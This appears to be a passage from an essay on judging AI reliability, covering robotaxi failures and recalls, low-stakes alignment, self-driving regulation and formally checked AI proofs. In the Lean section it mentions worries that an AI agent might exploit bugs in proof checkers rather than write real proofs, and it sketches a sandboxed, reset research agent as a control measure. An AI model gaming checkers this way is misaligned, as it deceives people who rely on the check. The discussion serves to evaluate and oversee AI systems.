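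In a similar failure on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions but no injuries, and says the suspected failure triggered safety stops. A hundred cars stopping at once can block a city's main roads, even if stopping is the safest response for one faulty car.

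### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo confirms in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cause was a faulty update, as Cummings had suspected. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then wrongly classified themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way.

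The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send a correction, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to issue a recall.

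Every car had this fault, but it caused a failure only when a car met a stopped bus in particular circumstances. The failures were therefore spread over several weeks, and the total danger probably grew roughly in proportion to how many there were. In San Francisco, the cars shared both a weakness and a trigger, because the traffic signals went dark for all of them at once. A shared fault is much more likely to cause a disaster when something can trigger it everywhere on the same day.

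The correction did not end the incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded 19 incidents. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, though some of the cars involved may not yet have received the correction.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether its signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, so human failures aren't always independent either.

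### Extreme cases and chosen moments

A single vehicle can also cause harm that does not show up in an average. Harm is heavy-tailed when rare, very damaging events account for a large share of the total. For example, suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 failures do 1 unit of harm each and the other does 100,000. The true average is about 11 units per failure, but a record of 1,000 failures has a 90% chance of containing no extreme case, which would make its average 1.

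Harm can also follow a power law, in which the chance that a failure does more than x units of harm is

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1.

When α is 1.2, the worst 1% of failures cause 46% of all the harm. When α is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, so the observed average tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Real harm has some upper limit, but we may learn little about that limit from a short record. This is a good reason to report how severe failures are and how bad the worst ones get, as well as the mean, as Pan and colleagues ask.

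Cruise's worst crash affected the company far more than it affected any average. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The California State Assembly says that the DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused a video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver. The injury and Cruise's alleged conduct afterwards both mattered, but a count of crashes would include the event as only one crash.

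An adversary can make a rare failure common, or trigger it when it would do the most harm. Bedigan (2025) describes a prank from July 2025, in which a group of 50 gathered on a long dead-end street in San Francisco and each person called a Waymo at the same moment. Waymo shut down service in the immediate area in response. Fifty cars would almost never arrive there together by chance.

In the example of the 1,000 people, someone who knew how to trigger the system's fault could make it fail during a flood or a big fire. They might have found the trigger by testing a private copy, as the Go attackers did. Reducing accidental failures from 0.1% of days to 0.01% would not stop this person unless the improvement also removed that trigger.

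### Repairing every copy at once

Shared software can be corrected much faster than people's habits, because one repair can reach every copy. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the company restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, keeping them off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high.

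Permanently fixing faults can outweigh the occasional bad day. Suppose the system's 0.1% failure rate comes from ten separate faults, each of which stops all 1,000 copies on 0.01% of days, and engineers permanently remove each fault after it first appears. There can then be at most ten bad days, with 10,000 failures in total. The 1,000 people would reach that total in less than three years and keep adding to it. If the harm of a bad day is tolerable, the system is clearly better in the long run.

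The calculation assumes that repairs work and that updates add no new faults. An update introduced the school-bus fault, and a later fault recurred after Waymo repaired it. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo stopped freeway driving and had updated its driverless vehicles by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. None of these caused a collision or an injury.

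California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and the temporary remedy was to keep them off freeways. Its low rate of injury crashes on ordinary streets did not resolve the regulator's concern about people working in closed lanes.

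Releasing an update in stages reduces the danger. If only 50 of the 1,000 copies receive it in the first week, a fault that appears immediately will stop 50 of them instead of all 1,000. Staging works less well when only unusual conditions trigger the fault, because the first 50 copies may not encounter them before the other 950 get the update.

Operators can also withdraw every copy before a predicted hazard. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company paused rides in November because of forecast storms. People can easily accept a pause while they have other ways to travel, but in a city that depended on robotaxis, withdrawing them all would also be a correlated failure.

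### Low stakes and high stakes

Repair helps only if the damage stays small until the repair is made. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, gives a more exact version of this condition for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can never matter much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may behave badly when it meets new kinds of cases, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

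In the formal version, ρ is the most that a single decision can cost, k is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Making 100 times as many decisions then raises this limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Christiano notes that such limits are proven for simpler kinds of learning but not for neural networks, though he expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also requires an accurate way to score decisions, and it is useful only when ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

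Running more copies makes that condition harder to meet. If each copy makes one decision a day and a corrective update takes 12 days, 1,000 copies will make 12,000 decisions before it arrives, compared with 12 for a single copy.

A situation is high-stakes when one or a few failures could do irreversible damage. If all 1,000 copies failing on the same day would do such damage, the system would have a 97% chance of causing it within ten years, despite its lower average failure rate. The 1,000 people would fail about 36,500 times in those years, but almost certainly never on that scale.

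Lowering the average failure rate helps, but it would have to fall very far. Halving the system's rate would leave an 84% chance of disaster within ten years. Bringing that chance down to 1% would require a failure rate of about one day in 360,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate from the record alone would take about 3,000 years without a failure. When the stakes are low, a few months of results would show roughly how much harm the system's mistakes do, and retraining could reduce it, but when the stakes are high, the first informative failure may be the disaster itself.

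Whether stakes are low depends partly on whose losses we consider. A fatal crash can't be undone for the victim, but a city choosing between human drivers and robotaxis can reasonably compare average deaths, because some people will die on its roads either way and no single crash threatens the city. That reasoning would not apply to a fault that could stop every ambulance during an earthquake.

Developers can sometimes lower the stakes by limiting what the system can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe. For a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a report, and the developers reset the data centre. As part of the argument, the developers must show both that training keeps the agent's error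 rate below some limit and that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. The researchers do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, so that no single decision by an AI system does much harm. If people did not understand the steps, they would have no reason to correct any of them, and things could still go badly wrong.

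## Is being safer than a human driver enough for permission to deploy?

About 40,000 people die on US roads every year. If driverless cars crash less often than people do, a regulator who withholds permission gives up some lives that the cars would have saved. The number saved each year is roughly

F × s × r,

where F is the number of road deaths, s is the share of driving that the cars take over and r is the reduction in deaths per mile. With 40,000 deaths, 5% of the driving and cars that are 10% safer than people, this comes to 200 lives a year. On this argument the cars need only be better than the drivers they replace.

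Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known version of this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model covered 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast people adopted self-driving cars, how fast those cars improved, how much people drove and how safe ordinary cars became. Waiting did not save lives in the long term in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

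RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of all driving by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People then adopt them faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

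The initial 10% advantage explains little of that difference. By the formula above, cars that do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer save 28,800 lives a year, compared with 200 for the early cars. Early deployment saves lives mainly by bringing forward the years when much safer cars are common. But the same reasoning could justify deploying cars that are 10% more dangerous than human drivers at first, since the 200 extra deaths a year would be far outweighed by reaching the later savings sooner. Anyone who argues for early deployment but requires the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers from the start therefore accepts a limit on maximising the total number of lives saved.

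Kalra and Groves found that waiting would do little harm only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible. Waymo has since come close to doing this, with a fleet of fewer than 5,000 cars and 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. This record makes it harder to justify deploying mediocre cars so that they can improve, but it also supports expanding a system that is already much safer than human drivers, because delaying expansion would now mean forgoing a larger benefit.

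Kalra thought the best safety threshold for approving self-driving cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect, because a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a stricter rule would.

### Safer than which driver, and in which car?

The engineer Philip Koopman is a leading critic of judging self-driving cars by net risk, meaning their total harm compared with human driving. He and the law professor William Widen accept that the cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but their paper *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) argues that this is only one of several conditions the cars should meet, and that it is hard to define.

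One difficulty is that human drivers vary widely in how safe they are. In a set of slides, Koopman (2024) attributes 28% of US road deaths to driving under the influence and 9% to distraction, and puts 60-year-old drivers at about 3.5 times as safe as 16-year-olds. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles, removing the deaths they cause would lower the death rate to about 72% of the average. A car 10% safer than average would have a rate of 90% of the average, a quarter higher than the sober drivers' rate, so deaths could rise if mostly sober people switched to such cars.

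Defenders of the average-driver benchmark can reply that the cars would replace drunk drivers too, and that people who have been drinking have a particularly good reason to call a robotaxi. This reply holds if the people who switch are at least as dangerous as the average driver. The benchmark also matters less when the car is much safer. A car with 80% fewer deaths than average would still have 72% fewer than the sober drivers in this calculation.

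Differences in safety equipment can also distort the comparison. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet that has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic only because every car has automatic emergency braking, even though the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall's analysis of early users of a partial-automation feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. The subsidised fleet would still save lives compared with older cars, but a regulator could save more by requiring the braking system without automated driving. Waymo's lead over human drivers does not seem to depend on such a subsidy, since it was almost as large against drivers of newer cars.

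### Who bears the remaining risk?

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that all cars become driverless and deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but thinks the public would rightly reject it. In a less extreme example, robotaxi passengers face no risk of dying while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths would fall by almost half, but people who couldn't afford the rides would be in much more danger.

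The best reply is that a regulator who refuses permission is also deciding who dies. The 30,000 people saved in the first example did not choose their risk either, and someone who didn't know which kind of road user they would be would prefer fewer deaths. But people know a good deal about how they use the roads, and someone who walks everywhere gains nothing from the safety of passengers. In the school example, a regulator could also require the company to stop its cars speeding through red lights, which would save the children without giving up the other lives. The choice is hard when protecting one group means more injuries to others.

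Koopman's argument is partly a prediction about public reaction, and outrage doesn't prove that a policy is wrong. But Kalra's worry about a backlash gives even someone who cares only about total deaths a reason to take public reaction seriously.

Koopman and Widen also object to excusing careless driving because the average is good. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the particular case, and a person who has saved a thousand lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide". One can reply that liability and permission are separate. A company can pay for a negligent crash and keep its permit, just as a city doesn't ban all human drivers because one of them ran a red light. The reply is weaker when the same mistake keeps happening. The same software drives every car in the fleet, and a person who repeatedly ran red lights would lose their licence. But it would be unfair to count violations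 without adjusting for distance, because a large fleet covers more miles in a week than most people drive in a lifetime.

Koopman would therefore replace the single total with a set of minimum requirements. If R is the harm that the system would do to a group of road users, and H is the harm that human drivers would do to that group, a net-risk standard asks only that

the sum of R over all groups < the sum of H over all groups.

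Koopman adds the condition that no identifiable group should face a substantially higher risk, so R should not be much above H for any group. He also wants systems to drive skillfully and defensively, obey traffic law, conform to industry safety standards and have no unresolved defects that would justify a recall. He sees no reason to wait for perfection once a system meets every requirement, and he accepts that the first systems to qualify might save somewhat fewer lives than the maximum possible.

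This approach needs an agreed list of groups. If a regulator tests 20 unrelated groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that harms none of them more than human drivers do still has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. Companies, on the other hand, would be tempted to define groups so broadly that the average hides the danger.

### Permission before proof

Most of the miles needed to measure the death rate come from deployment, so a regulator can't demand them beforehand. Koopman and Widen put Britain's rate at one death per 192 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse would take 576 million miles without a fatal crash. Koopman and Widen conclude that regulators should rely more on established engineering standards, which require a company to look for hazards and reduce them before anyone gets hurt.

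Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a limited deployment can show fairly soon whether a system is dangerous. That is a good reason to start small, but a regulator still has to decide what to require of the first cars. The rules in Britain, in California and at the United Nations handle this differently.

### Britain: the careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer overall than they would otherwise be.

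The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, had consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The government chose the first. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a draft statement published for consultation in June, explains that the average includes people who are drunk, distracted, or skilled but careless. The government rejected a higher standard partly because it would delay the safety benefits, which is the early-deployment argument applied to a threshold above the average.

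The draft sets no numerical target, because British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. Instead it lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and taking care around vulnerable road users. One is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Another is that any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

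Britain is therefore asking mainly for competence in particular situations. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is reasonable for people, since someone who handles one junction well can usually handle the next. It is riskier for AI, as the hip-fracture program showed when it missed an obvious break. The Act also requires the government to monitor the vehicles and report on their safety every year, which could reveal failures that the tests missed.

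Parliament has to approve the statement before the government can authorise any vehicles under the Act. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed legislation.

### California: stages, a safety case and limits

Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, and heavy vehicles 500,000.

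Driving these distances can expose faults, but it provides little evidence of average safety. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a driver twice as dangerous would have a 69% chance.

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a defined use. Its main claim might be that the car is safe on certain streets in dry weather. Supporting claims, each with its own test results, could be that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely when a sensor fails. A reviewer can examine this reasoning more easily than the reasoning behind a single crash rate, but the company chooses the argument, so the reviewer also has to look for hazards it left out. Inside Global Tech, a blog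 by the law firm Covington, reports that the case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside technical help if needed.

The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it is satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. The test does not explicitly compare the system with human drivers. California therefore relies mainly on evidence about testing and management, and on its power to intervene later.

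That power is now more flexible. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now restrict the number of cars, where they drive, their speed and the weather they operate in. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV can also limit their hours or require a person on board, and a company can ask it to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how the company has fixed the problem.

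### The UN rules: management and monitoring

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring them after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that manufacturers must specify the roads, speeds, weather and lighting in which the system may drive. They must also investigate incidents and update their hazard assessment with what they learn.

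The rules require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but they set this standard only as a general concept. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply it, for example by comparing the system with a model driver or checking particular behaviours. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

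The rules are not yet in force everywhere they are meant to apply. The forum approved them under two treaties. Under one, a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States belongs to the other, under which each country decides whether to write the rules into its own law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

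### One system under each standard

Suppose that human drivers injure 1,000 people over 265 million miles, which is close to Waymo's benchmark rate if each crash injures one person. Over the same distance, an automated system injures 200 people, but 75 of them are cyclists, whereas human drivers injure 50 cyclists. The company finds that 45 of the 75 cyclist injuries happen on night trips along certain streets with bicycle lanes, where the car turns across the lane without giving way. These trips make up a tenth of the miles. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a regulator returned these trips to human drivers.

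| People injured | Human drivers | System everywhere | System barred from those trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 850 | 80 | 155 |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 45 | 50 |
| Cyclists | 50 | 75 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 240 |

A net-risk standard would permit the system everywhere, but Koopman's requirements would exclude it from the night trips, because it makes cycling 50% more dangerous and a careful driver would give way before turning. With that restriction, every group is safer than it was with human drivers, so the system could qualify if it met his other requirements.

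Britain's draft would probably lead to the same result. The system easily satisfies the aim of improving road safety overall, but it falls short of a careful driver in one specific situation, and a 50% increase in risk for cyclists looks disproportionate when everyone else is safer. But the principles are considerations for a minister to weigh, so refusal wouldn't be automatic.

In California, the decision would depend on whether the DMV considered the risk to cyclists unreasonable. If so, the DMV could allow the system but keep it off those streets at night. Under the UN rules, much would depend on the manufacturer's safety case. A manufacturer that had found the problem and excluded those trips from the system's operating conditions would have a much better argument than one that reported only the 80% reduction.

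All of this assumes that someone knows the car injures more cyclists than human drivers do. Such a car would have about a 1.4% chance of injuring even one cyclist in California's 50,000 driverless test miles. A fleet that drove 3 million miles a week would injure about 44 cyclists in a year, compared with 29 for human drivers over the same distance. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but a small fleet might take many years to show it. Testers could find the fault much sooner by sending the car past cyclists at night and checking, as a driving examiner would, whether it gives way.

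The restriction leaves 240 people injured instead of 200. Supporters of early deployment could fairly object that it protects 40 cyclists but leaves 80 other people to be injured. Still, the restriction keeps 95% of the reduction in injuries that the system offers, and the regulator can lift it once the company has taught the car to give way.

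## When can checking each result replace trust in the system?

In some tasks, people can check every result before using it. If the check is sound, the system that produces the results can be unreliable, because its errors waste time but never reach the user. Kleppmann (2025) makes this argument in *Prediction* about language models that write proofs. It doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because a proof checker will reject the invalid proof and the model will have to try again. Driverless cars don't allow this kind of checking. A regulator can't inspect each manoeuvre before the car makes it, and so has to judge the system as a whole.

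Suppose a system gets a task right with probability s on each independent attempt, an attempt costs c and a check costs k. If the check accepts every correct result and rejects every wrong one, the average cost of an accepted result is

(c + k) / s.

If the success rate s is 10%, and each attempt costs $1 to make and $2 to check, a correct result costs $30 on average. If each check instead requires $150 of a specialist's time, that average rises to $1,510, and it may be cheaper to have the specialist do the task.

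The check has to be very good, though. If it wrongly accepts a share q of the wrong results, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − s)q / [s + (1 − s)q].

If the check accepts 1% of wrong results (q = 1%), only about 0.05% of accepted results are wrong when the system is right 95% of the time. That share rises to 8% when the system is right 10% of the time, and to about half when it is right 1% of the time. An imperfect check therefore still depends on a fairly reliable system. The check also becomes less reliable if the system learns which errors the check misses, much as the Go attacker learned which positions KataGo misjudged.

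Checking each result works well for proofs because a proof has no effect until someone relies on it, and a fully written-out proof contains everything a checker needs. A diagnosis is harder to check because, although a second doctor can reread the scan, treatment often can't wait for the follow-up that would show who was right. A driving manoeuvre may have to be carried out within a second or two, and the clearest evidence of whether it was safe comes afterwards.

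### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a particular line. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. There was no paper, only a four-page note and source code for the proof assistant Lean (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

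Lean works with formal proofs, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An author writes a precise statement and then code that builds a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the author has already proved, and it rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why they chose a step. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

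*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the release, certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers then ran several checkers on this export, including some that third parties wrote in other programming languages. Because the export is an inert file, malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checks.

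Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an extra axiom. A few days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run.

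People now have to trust the checkers instead of Claude, but a checker is a much smaller program, and anyone can study it or write another. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some then worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

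Running several checkers helps if they don't all share the same bug. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. Volunteers used it as one of their checkers on the Riemann hypothesis.

Nobody had to understand the argument to confirm that it was correct, so the checks did little to explain it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of AI, and the 265-page second draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. People who want to use the ideas in the Lean proof elsewhere may therefore have to wait, though they can already rely on it to know that the hypothesis it proves is true.

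### Does the theorem say what people meant?

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false because it fails when a, b and c are all zero.

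People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a definition accidentally described objects that can't exist, any claim about all such objects would be true and easy to prove. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader would think someone had solved the original problem.

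People had settled the wording of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, so Claude could not choose an easier statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

Some statements are harder to vet. Formalising just the statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When Buzzard wrote the Xena post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the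 classification. He considered the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

Sometimes the code released with a paper proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One of the papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

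### What did Claude prove about 123 software libraries?

A program's behaviour follows from its code, so people can state and prove properties of that behaviour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) notes that the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash.

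A fuzz test can show that a program crashes, but it can't try every input. The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. Claude's proofs cover all of them at 239 entry points, where the tests feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

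The guarantee holds only if the library runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and an operating system that behaves like the project's model of Linux. It doesn't apply to the library compiled for another kind of chip, or to an input of 65 megabytes. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the guarantee covers the patched code but not the older copies people are still running.

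It also leaves out most of what users want from a library. An image library that opened every photograph as a black rectangle could still satisfy the property, as long as it didn't crash or fail an assertion. A company could reasonably stop looking for crashes within the stated limits, but it would still have to test whether the library gives the right output.

Claude also failed to prove the property for some targets, which left users without a guarantee but didn't give anyone a false one. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets.

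A more ambitious specification can cover more of what matters. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines describing the properties and the processor, equal to 0.4% of the proof's length. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, because an error in them could undermine the guarantee even if every proof step were valid.

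### Finding an error without knowing the answer

Most tasks have no complete check of this kind. Even so, two answers can contradict each other, and then at least one must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* turns this into a general test. Let f be the system, x₁ and x₂ two inputs, P a relation between the inputs and Q a relation that must then hold between the correct answers. A consistent system satisfies

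P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40% for the group stage, we can tell before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

The researchers applied four such rules to the chess engine Leela. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change a position's value if there are no pawns and no one can castle. Swapping the two sides' pieces, along with the player to move, shouldn't change it either. The value should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and almost the same after the move Leela rates best. Leela scored positions from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), searching 400 positions for each evaluation.

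| Rule | Cases tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

When two positions have the same true value but their scores differ by d, at least one score must be wrong by d/2 or more. Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances was 68%. After Leela's recommended move, the estimate was 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

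Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that deliberately looked for contradictions on rotated and reflected boards found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

Later results are mixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite research in which the chess engine Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched more deeply. They also tested six general-purpose language models from 2025, which were far less consistent. Even the best model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of 500 pairs of rotated positions. The models often declared the rotated positions illegal. Averaging over only the pairs that received two ordinary scores would have hidden most of these failures. For one model, that average covered only 32 of the 500 pairs.

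Some of those pairs were not exactly equivalent, because rotation removed the right to castle. The researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish's two scores were within 0.8 pawns of each other, so a gap of more than three pawns was still a strong sign of a mistake. On the other equivalence tests, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judged against Stockfish.

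Consistent answers can still be wrong. A program that called every chess position a draw would pass all four of Leela's tests but be useless. A developer could also make an engine pass the rotation test by averaging its scores over all eight orientations of the board. That would remove the contradictions, but an error common to all eight would remain. A contradiction gives an operator a reason to withhold an answer, but passing the tests doesn't show that the answer is safe to use.

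### Four conditions

Checking each result can replace trust in the system if the check happens before the result takes effect, takes less work than doing the task, is independent of the system, and covers everything that matters.

| Check | Before the result takes effect? | Cheaper than the task? | Independent of the producer? | Covers what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to know whether it is true |
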